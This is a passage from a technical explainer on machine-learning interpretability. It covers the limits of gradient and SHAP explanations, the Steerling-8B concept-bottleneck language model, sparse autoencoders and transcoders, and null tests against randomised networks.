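which reaches zero at d = 1.2. The explanation has doubled the distance, and with ten features that multiplies the volume of the region by 1,024. Without any limits, the slope settles nothing beyond the record itself, and the score could turn negative arbitrarily close to it.

A reported slope of 0.9 adds only 0.01, since it is already near the worst case that the applicant had to allow for.

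A curvature limit can also be too loose to be useful. The curvature of x + 0.1 sin(50x) never exceeds 250, so its slope of −4 at x = 3.204 predicts the output at distance d with an error of at most 125d². The slope predicts a fall of 0.04 for a step of 0.01, with an error of at most 0.0125. It predicts a fall of 0.4 for a step of 0.1, but the limit allows an error of up to 1.25. The gradient is informative by the formal definition in both cases, because the definition doesn't measure how much a reader learns. Günther and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

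### Restricting the model or certifying the explanation

These results affect the choice between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanation, because a local post-hoc explanation supports reliable conclusions about other inputs only if the reader knows the model was already restricted, or if someone certifies a suitable restriction and discloses it with the explanation. If a lender uses a shallow tree but doesn't tell applicants, the SHAP values they receive are no more informative to them than those of a deep tree.

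Restricting a network's curvature could let a reader draw conclusions from its slopes without understanding its millions of weights. This gives the smooth networks described earlier a use beyond clearer pictures. But the low average curvature that Srinivas and colleagues measured isn't enough, because an average allows sharp bends at some inputs. The reader needs an upper limit on curvature, which a ReLU network doesn't have at its creases.

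A certificate can also apply only near one input. Günther and colleagues propose reporting the gradient with a radius r and a number δ, and guaranteeing that the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance within that radius. In the approval example, a certificate with r = 1.2 and δ = 0.5 would give the applicant the same region of certain approval without limiting the model elsewhere.

Anchors with perfect precision and closest counterfactuals include a certificate of this kind. If the nearest refusal to an approved record is at distance 2, the model approves every record closer than that. But most software searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the closest. For models that combine many trees, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that finding closest counterfactuals requires computationally intensive exhaustive enumeration. It develops another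 type of counterfactual that guarantees a changed prediction for more than a single returned point, and finds that these generally require no more feature changes than those from popular methods.

The reader must also be able to trust the certificate. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) warn in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a provider whose interests conflict with the reader's can make explanations look harmless.

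Applicants could pool their predictions and explanations to check whether each explanation fits other people's results. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can require a very large amount of data, because checking an explanation requires results from several people in the region it covers. For example, a region spanning the middle half of the population on each of 30 independent features would contain about one person in a billion. The paper concludes that in such settings only an auditor with more access to the model could check the explanations.

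### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) starts from a specific question about the model, such as whether increasing a feature's value would increase the output. Its theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if a prediction's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of their separate attributions.

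If a class of models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, conclusions drawn from certain feature attributions can provably be no better than random guesses. Someone who answers "yes" at random 70 per cent of the time is right in 70 per cent of the cases where the answer is yes and 30 per cent of those where it is no. These two rates always add up to 100 per cent for a random guesser, and no rule based on these attributions alone can guarantee a higher total.

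In a model with one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output from the baseline. All functions with the same outputs at the baseline and at x₀ therefore get the same attribution, whether they are rising or falling at x₀. For the ripple function at x = 3.204, integrated gradients gives an attribution of +3.2, but a small increase in x lowers the output.

Günther and colleagues cover more kinds of explanation than Bilodeau and colleagues, including anchors and counterfactuals, and don't need to specify the reader's question. But they count only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider conclusions that are uncertain but right more often than chance, so their result applies to readers who would accept probable conclusions from SHAP.

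Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can be used to answer questions about a very small neighbourhood, whereas Günther and colleagues call them uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Both are right, because every differentiable model with a non-zero slope has some step size below which the slope gives the correct direction of change, but that size differs between models and can't be determined from the slope alone.

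An explanation of the wrong form can fail even for a simple model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail for some extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds that the same method can also rank correlated features differently for equally good models. A ranking that correctly describes the lender's current model may therefore change after retraining, even if the new model predicts just as well.

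Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Suppose the applicant above plans changes that would move their record a distance of 3 in a straight line. If slopes never exceed 1, two further queries, at distances of 1.2 and 2.4, are enough to establish approval along the whole line, provided both scores are above 0.6. Only the lender can run these queries, not the applicant. For someone who wants to know whether a particular change would lead to approval, the model's prediction for the changed record is a better answer than a list of feature importances.

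### Uses that need less

Günther and colleagues don't conclude that local explanations are useless. A developer debugging a model can run it as often as necessary, so an explanation only has to suggest what to test. For example, if a gradient picture highlights a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, the developer can remove the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. A misleading picture wastes some time, but the developer doesn't have to believe it. Someone exploring a dataset can likewise use explanations to form hypotheses. Applicants and patients usually can't run such tests.

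Certainty may also be too strict a standard. A reader who thinks sudden changes in slope are unlikely can reasonably learn something from a gradient. But this belief serves the same purpose as a limit on curvature, and it needs support from facts about the kind of model in use. It would be wrong for a ReLU network with sharp creases close to most inputs.

Other explanations are meant to help people make decisions about the world, and don't need to reveal how the model behaves elsewhere. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, such as whether to order a biopsy. They prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the patient's features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two. An explanation could still help a doctor use the features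 better, because a doctor, unlike the ideal decision-maker, may not know how all the available information relates to the disease.

In Guo and colleagues' example with chest X-rays and patient records, using the features raised the ideal decision-maker's expected score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score without them. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example-based explanation each conveyed much less than this on their own, though the examples conveyed more than LIME or SHAP. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experimental studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

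## Applying both routes to language models

A lender can try a five-question scorecard before using a neural network, but no scorecard can summarise a contract or continue a computer program. Builders of language models therefore have to leave most of the network unrestricted. They can still restrict one part of it before training, or fit simpler functions to its internal calculations afterwards.

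A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn each position in the text into a hidden state h, a list of several thousand numbers. An output head then gives every token y in the vocabulary a score, called a logit:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

Here W_y is a list of learned weights for the token y, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The head is only a linear formula, but the individual numbers in h rarely mean anything to a person. Researchers therefore often try to explain language models by rewriting h, or the calculations that produce it, in terms people can name.

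### A concept library for Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The model has about 8 billion parameters and is a concept bottleneck with an extra, unlabelled channel.

A concept bottleneck needs labels, and Guide Labs found existing lists of concepts too narrow for general text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company built its own library, Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short chunks of text with their topics, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Guide Labs grouped and merged these, added short lists for tone and similar attributes, and ended up with 33,732 concepts. About 38 per cent belong to science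 and 8 per cent to medicine. A smaller model then labelled 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens, with these concepts.

An automatic pipeline can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs had people check the concepts and their names. Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They recognised a concept in 55 per cent of their responses and called the words incoherent in 17 per cent. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted such words. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. The pipeline therefore names a clear group of words about as well as a person does, but some groups aren't clear, and 34 concepts are a small sample of 33,732.

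### Splitting each score into concepts

The concept layer lies between the network's last ordinary layer and the output head. For each named concept i, it computes an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a learned vector Kᵢ. The sum of these products is k̂. The layer does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which have no labels during training, and their sum is û. The residual ε is whatever remains of the hidden state:

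h = k̂ + û + ε

Since the output head is linear, every logit splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The named part splits further into one term, kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y), for each concept. Suppose a concept called "legal procedure" has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the weights for "court" is 2.5. The concept then adds 2.0 to the logit of "court". The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, so a reader has up to 160 terms and a residual to consider.

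A concept can add a positive term to a token's logit without making that token more probable. If "legal procedure" adds 2.0 to the logit of "court" but 2.4 to that of "trial", it favours "trial" over "court". To learn why the model produced one word instead of another, a reader can subtract one word's terms from the other's, concept by concept.

The split is exact because ε is defined as the remainder, so it would be exact even with random concept vectors. With the residual included, the output head receives h itself, so the layer doesn't limit which functions the finished network can compute. The same was true of self-explaining networks, whose terms add up correctly even when their coefficients are uninformative. In both designs, training has to make the terms meaningful.

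An earlier version did restrict the model. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a layer that passed only k̂ + û to the output head. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Training without the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, from about 36 to 31 per cent. This was a large loss, since guessing would score 25 per cent, and the company kept the residual.

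### Training the concepts

Training minimises the prediction loss plus three weighted penalties:

prediction loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × independence loss

The concept loss compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label records only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so training first computes the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

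Four tokens with activations of 0.3 each give 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply what correctly labelled named concepts would leave out, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Training also drops the residual at random, so the model learns not to depend on it.

This joint training encourages concept leakage. To limit it, Guide Labs first feeds the output head the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones, then gradually mixes in the predictions. In small models, the company compared keeping half of this substitution throughout the test with phasing it out. Both versions predicted equally well. A language model rated how well the tokens each concept promoted matched its name, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was about 3.7 with half the substitution and 2.6 when it was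 phased out, so good prediction didn't ensure that concepts kept their meanings.

Steerling-8B also learns from masked text. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns to restore hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. A mask thus becomes a familiar sign that information is missing, as in the fine-tuned models of Madsen and colleagues. Too much masking harmed performance during pretraining. As the typical share of hidden tokens rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. A further 150 billion tokens of training, with masking rates spread evenly, more than made up the loss.

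Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline, to show which words of a prompt affected the output. This is better than using a baseline the model has never seen. But integrated gradients also evaluates the model on blends of a mask and a word, which never appear in training. Replacing a word with a mask and running the model again would be a more direct test.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

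*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines inherent interpretability relative to a kind of attribution and a set of interventions. The training procedure must produce models that meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Support in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the attribution help to compute the output | The concept sums feed the output head |
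| Agreement | The attribution predicts an intervention's effect on a logit, within a set tolerance | The terms are exact for edits to the concept layer |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for these interventions | Training includes masked words and some concept edits |
| Interpretation | Each variable's description matches what it encodes | Labels guide the named concepts, and people checked a sample |
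| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the attribution reports the rest | Named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88 per cent |

The predicted and actual effects of an edit agree only if the residual ε keeps its old value. In that case, setting the activation of "legal procedure" to zero lowers the logit of "court" by exactly 2.0. Recomputing ε afterwards would restore h and cancel the change. The list of terms also predicts only the immediate logits, not what follows if the edit changes the next word and that word passes through the whole network.

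The definition doesn't require people to understand the whole model. The concept layer holds about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters, and nearly all the rest are in an ordinary, opaque transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A reader can see that "legal procedure" raised the score of "court", but not how the network arrived at the concept's activation of 0.8. A concept bottleneck for photographs has the same limitation.

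### How much passes through named concepts

Guide Labs measures coverage by adding the absolute sizes of the named and unnamed parts of a logit and dividing by the total for all three parts:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average was 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after instruction tuning. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a similar figure of over 84 per cent.

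None of these figures shows what share the named concepts contribute. A logit of 4 could consist of 3 from named concepts, 0.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual, or of 0.5, 3 and 0.5 respectively. Both splits score 0.875, although a reader would learn much more from the first. Parts that cancel can also raise the score. If the named part is 5, the unnamed part is −5 and the residual is 1, the score is 0.91 even though the net logit equals the residual.

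Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) labels the unnamed concepts after training. It lists the tokens that each concept promotes most and assigns a label if those tokens share a theme. Some unnamed concepts stand for British spellings, typing errors or broken Unicode characters. The unnamed concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. Because this labelling is post-hoc, an unknown share of the ante-hoc design's coverage depends on post-hoc explanation.

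The announcement also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the large loss from training without a residual, because the finished model was trained with the residual removed at random moments. The small effect supports the claim that concepts carry most of the information those benchmarks need. But many such benchmarks only require a model to rank a few given answers, which is less demanding than writing text.

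### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained next-token and diffusion models of different sizes, with and without the concept layer, to see how the layer's effect on loss changes with scale. It then fitted curves in which the loss falls as a power of training compute. Adding the layer changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. The company concludes that the layer raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

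A more negative exponent means that the loss falls faster, so the models with concepts seem to improve more quickly. Guide Labs attributes this to a handicap at the smallest sizes. The library stays the same size while the network grows, so the layer makes up 89 per cent of a model with a 10-million-parameter network, 4 per cent of Steerling-8B and, by projection, under 1 per cent of the largest models. Part of the handicap therefore shrinks with scale.

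The study covers the three orders of magnitude of computation that the company describes only because it includes Steerling-8B. The fitted models with concepts span a factor of 31 in computation, and Steerling-8B used almost 250 times as much as the largest of them. The better of two extrapolations predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference may partly reflect Steerling-8B's different mix of training data. The published comparison contains no otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so the offset at that size is also an extrapolation.

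The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times more computation, averaged 57.8 per cent, so Steerling-8B scored about 11 per cent lower in relative terms. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but trailed OLMo 2 7B (67.3). After instruction training, it averaged 33.6 per cent on a different set of six benchmarks, while five peers averaged 45.4 per cent, a relative gap of 26 per cent.

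Neither gap shows how much the concept layer alone reduces performance, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and amount of computation. The peers date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison also doesn't show how much the design would reduce the performance of a leading model of late 2026.

### Testing control over the output

If the concepts drive the output, changing them should change the text in a predictable way. Guide Labs tested this by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states at several layers. A language model then scored the resulting text from 0 to 2, separately for the presence of the concept and for quality. After pretraining, this steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better combination. About a third of the concepts never activated, however strong the signal,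 and Guide Labs links this failure to rarer concepts.

The company then added short training phases in which the model had to respond to inserted concepts. After these phases and the rest of the additional training, the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. So a vector for each concept was not enough for reliable control, and the model also had to train on the intervention, as the validity condition requires.

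*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable outside test of Steerling-8B on 400 medical cases. One physician had written 200 of the cases, of which 132 described a hazard. The model recognised 47 of these hazards and missed 85. The researchers then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Their best simple setting, which set those activations to zero, corrected 17 of the missed cases but made 25 of the correct ones wrong. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

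These numbers are close to what instability alone would produce. If the model had answered every case afresh with the same 36 per cent success rate, it would have corrected about 30 wrong answers and spoiled about 30 right ones. The test shows that this intervention didn't help, but it is weaker evidence on whether the concepts normally influence the answers. Basu and colleagues also describe the library as medical, but only about one in twelve of its concepts is. A general library may not distinguish hazards finely enough for triage.

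### Transformers with few connections

A concept layer leaves the network below it opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the whole network instead. In an ordinary, dense transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and one weight can serve many unrelated purposes. The researchers' algorithm sets most weights to exactly zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

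They judged readability by the size of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that can perform a task by itself, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in a program. An algorithm finds a circuit by removing as many neurons and other components as it can while keeping the loss on the task below a target. It removes a component by fixing its activation at its average value. The size of the circuit is the number of connections left. Circuit size resembles effective complexity, the smallest number of features that keeps a model's loss within a tolerance, but it counts internal connections instead of features.

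Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The researchers also removed only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the network did depend on the circuit. A stricter accuracy target requires a larger circuit, so the figure of 16 applies to these simple tasks at the chosen target.

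At a given size, making the weights sparser reduces what the model can do, and using a larger model only partly avoids this trade-off. The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is far below the size of Steerling-8B.

A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained to people one at a time, far more than in dense models. The comparison includes a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories. An explanation of a weight could apply to every task that uses the weight, whereas a circuit explains only the task it was extracted for.

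Gao and colleagues also tried to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert each model's hidden states into the other's. Text can then pass through some dense layers and some sparse ones, and training requires every such mixture to predict well. This makes the sparse model a surrogate for the dense one. Matching layer by layer is stricter than matching final outputs, but the dense model could still compute the same hidden states in a different way.

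### Sparse autoencoders

Most post-hoc work on the inside of language models uses a smaller surrogate. A sparse autoencoder takes the hidden states of a finished model and learns to rewrite each one as a sum of a few features from a long list:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation aᵢ, which is zero for most features at most positions. The classic objective is

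average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term keeps the sum faithful to the hidden state, and the second keeps it simple. Training usually fixes the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could double a direction's length and halve its activation, which would reduce the penalty without changing the sum. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each feature most and proposes a name for it.

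The penalty also distorts the features. Suppose a hidden state consists of one feature with strength s. The objective is then (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = s − λ/2, or at a = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is reduced to 0.9 and a feature of strength 0.08 is reduced to 0. Some newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalizing their size.

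The objective can even reward learning a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model represents "French" and "legal" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Describing a French legal text with both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "French legal text" feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same hidden state with an activation of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. If the list has room, the autoencoder may therefore learn the combined feature, although the model handles its two parts separately.

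A small error in ĥ can greatly change the model's output, because squared error weights all directions equally, while later layers may respond strongly to a faint component that the autoencoder dropped. Researchers therefore also substitute ĥ for h inside the model and measure how much worse it predicts, which indicates how much relevant information the features miss. When OpenAI did this in 2024 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computation.

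Adding back the error h − ĥ recovers h exactly, as adding the residual does in Steerling-8B, so the two approaches share the same algebra. However, Steerling-8B's training also shapes h to suit the concepts, while an autoencoder is fitted to the hidden states that ordinary training produced.

Basu and colleagues tested an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, on the same medical cases. Raising the 20 features most associated with hazards changed none of the model's classifications. However, they had trained the autoencoder's 16,384 features on only 62,662 hidden states, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. Changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

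In the same study, a linear classifier applied to the model's hidden states ranked a hazardous case above a benign one 98.2 per cent of the time, while the model's answers identified only 45 per cent of the hazards. Such a classifier is simpler than an autoencoder for detecting something that already has labels. But it shows only that h contains the information, not that the model uses it.

### Transcoders and replacement models

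A sparse autoencoder describes what a hidden state contains without explaining how the network calculated it. A transcoder imitates a calculation. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A transcoder receives the same input x as an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output from a few active features:

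average of ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + a penalty on active features

Each feature has weights for reading its input and weights for writing its output, so researchers can calculate how strongly one feature activates another in a later layer.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) used transcoders whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. Substituting these transcoders for every MLP layer produces a replacement model, which serves as a surrogate for a large part of the network. On its own, the most capable version predicted the same next token as the original model about half the time. In the other cases, its computation explains a different token from the one the original model produced.

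To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add the transcoders' errors back and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output, and they can draw a graph of the features that led to it. They tested the graphs by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the effects matched the graphs' predictions. Such tests are necessary because the corrections guarantee the match on the original prompt. The graphs don't explain why attention moved information from one word to another. Anthropic reported that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

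### Random features and different seeds

Features that make sense to people are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own variables, because partly random autoencoders do almost as well as fully trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at random values and trained only the rest. Substituting the resulting hidden states into the language model caused only slightly more damage than using a fully trained autoencoder. When training could adjust the random directions a little, the autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones and sometimes better. In a test that predicted labels from the five most useful features, the frozen versions were 3 to 8 per cent worse.

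This is possible because a hidden state can be built in many ways from a very long list of random directions, and the trained part can learn which directions to combine. The finding casts more doubt on the tests than on the features, since a trained feature may still correspond to something the model uses. But when random directions score nearly as well, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that it does.

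The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed used to start its training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose used different seeds to train autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Because the features vary this much, the list from one autoencoder cannot be the complete set of the model's variables.

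Paulo and Belrose recommended treating the features as a practical way to divide up the hidden states, without assuming that the list is complete or unique. Peng, Movva and colleagues, also in 2025, argued that autoencoders are poor tools for acting on known concepts but good for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. On this view, an unstable list does little harm, since a researcher can test each suggested concept directly on the model. A feature that recurs across seeds is a better candidate, though it may recur only because every run has the same bias toward combinations such as "French legal text".

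*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites both problems as reasons to fix the concepts before training. Different training runs of Steerling-8B would share 33,732 concept names, which makes their explanations easier to compare. But nothing in the objective ties the 101,196 unnamed concepts to particular meanings, so those could vary with the seed, as an autoencoder's features do.

### Cost, coverage and what remains unexplained

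| Method | Main cost | Covers | Leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer | Labelling the training text and training a new model | The last step of every prediction | How the network activates concepts, and the residual |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times more computation for similar ability | All connections, though people have read only some | Tasks and weights that nobody has examined |
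| Sparse autoencoder | Training a surrogate for each layer studied | The contents of those layers | How layers calculate the features, and the reconstruction error |
| Transcoder replacement model | Training surrogates for all MLP layers | The MLP calculations | Attention patterns and the surrogates' errors |

Only a model's builder can use the ante-hoc methods. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU hours, and adding its concept layer to another model would mean repeating most of that work. Autoencoders and transcoders need access to a model's internals but leave its predictions unchanged. They need to be retrained, or at least rechecked, when the model changes, whereas a concept layer changes along with the model.

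The choice of route depends as much on the question as on the cost. A publisher that wants to know whether medical or legal concepts contributed to an answer can name those concepts in advance, and a concept layer shows their contributions for every token. An investigator looking for a behaviour that nobody anticipated needs a method that can find new concepts. Atlas has only eight labels for categories relevant to AI alignment, so a form of deception that its designers didn't foresee would have to show up among the unnamed concepts or in the residual. The investigator would then have to interpret it, as with an autoencoder.

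## Checking the result and choosing a route

A concept layer leaves most of a language model unexplained, and an autoencoder may find features that the model doesn't use. Whichever route a team takes, it should test the explanation before anyone relies on it, starting with the tests that take the least effort.

### Stating the questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts from an "interpretability task" with three parts: a distribution μ of questions about the model, a set E of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation e is

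L(e) = average, over questions drawn from μ, of D(the model's actual answer, the answer worked out from e)

A lender might ask whether each applicant refused last year would still have been refused after paying off one debt. The permitted explanations might be scorecards with up to five terms, and D might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A risk of 0.08 then means that the scorecard answers 8 per cent of these questions wrongly.

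An explanation fails at this stage if nobody can name a question it could get wrong. "The map shows what the network looks at" is a common example. A team can also pick easy questions, such as ones about applicants far from the threshold. The framework doesn't prevent this, but it requires the team to report which questions it chose.

The question also determines what evidence is needed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. As with the classifier for medical hazards, activations that predict refusals may play no part in causing them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusals on the prompts tested. That doesn't show that they are the only mechanism, or that the change would work on new kinds of attack.

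### Fresh inputs and interventions

Next, the team should measure the risk on fresh inputs, as it would for any surrogate. An explanation can have low risk on those inputs and still fail when someone changes an input. Suppose a credit score is twice an applicant's income, and nearly all applicants deposit their whole income in one account. A surrogate that doubles the deposits will match almost every real record. But if an applicant's income rises by 1 and the deposits stay the same, the score rises by 2 while the surrogate's output doesn't change, so the surrogate would mislead an applicant who wanted advice.

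Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer two measures for explanations of single predictions:

consistency at x = share of the inputs given the same explanation as x that get the same prediction as x

sufficiency at x = share of the inputs to which x's explanation applies that get the same prediction as x

Suppose a lender tells 200 refused applicants that the reason was "two missed payments", and gives that reason to nobody else. The reason's consistency is 100 per cent, because everyone who received it was refused. But another 50 applicants also missed two payments, and the lender approved 40 of them. The lender therefore refused only 210 of the 250 people to whom the reason applies, so its sufficiency is 84 per cent. An applicant would reasonably object that other people with two missed payments got loans.

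Consistency and sufficiency are equal for a surrogate tree, because each explanation applies to exactly the inputs in its leaf. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision. SHAP values, unlike LIME's explanations, are perfectly consistent, because they add up to the prediction minus a constant.

However, perfect consistency can mean very little. A system that gives every applicant a unique explanation is always consistent, because no two applicants can share an explanation and get different decisions. Dasgupta and colleagues show that nobody can verify an unknown explanation system from examples unless its explanations repeat often enough, so a team should report how many inputs share each one. Both measures also depend on the population. The paper's example is an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia.

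### Comparing with a randomised model

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many it ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

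The remedy is a null test. A researcher replaces the trained network's weights with random ones, runs the whole analysis again, and repeats this B times. If the explanation of the trained network gets some score, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing 12 layers separately and correcting for the multiple tests would require at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with each random network's best layer avoids the need for so many.

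*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports null tests of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. The first probes used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes can work on a randomised network because it still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews.

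Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. In another model, Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word embeddings, the model's input vectors for each token, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation, which fell to about 38 per cent after the embeddings passed through randomised layers. Probes on the last trained layers did significantly better than those on the random ones, so training had added something.

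A score that fails a null test is no evidence that the network learned to compute the information, though the information may still be present. Randomising the whole network tests for any effect of training, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add to them.

### Refitting with new seeds

The team should then repeat the explanation procedure with new random seeds. If the explanations and their risks both differ, more samples or a better search may resolve the difference. The next step is less clear when different explanations fit equally well.

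*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X that is 0 or 1, copies it to two internal nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation keeps some of the nodes and sets the others to zero. The table shows how often each explanation gives the wrong output when X is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Nodes kept | Ordinary inputs | After setting A to 1 | After setting B to 1 |
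|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three explanations fit the network's behaviour perfectly on ordinary inputs: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between A and B, so a search would return one of them depending on its random seed. Removing either node from the network leaves the output unchanged, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Setting each node to 1 shows that the correct explanation is A and B together. In a large network, researchers often don't know which interventions would distinguish between the explanations, and they should then report all those that fit.

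Retraining the model is a separate test. Many equally accurate models may exist (the Rashomon set), and correct explanations of them can conflict. In the example with income and deposits, one training run might produce a score of twice the income and another a score of twice the deposits, and both would predict equally well. If two lenders each used one of these models, one would tell a refused applicant that the reason was income and the other that it was deposits, and each explanation would be faithful to the lender's model.

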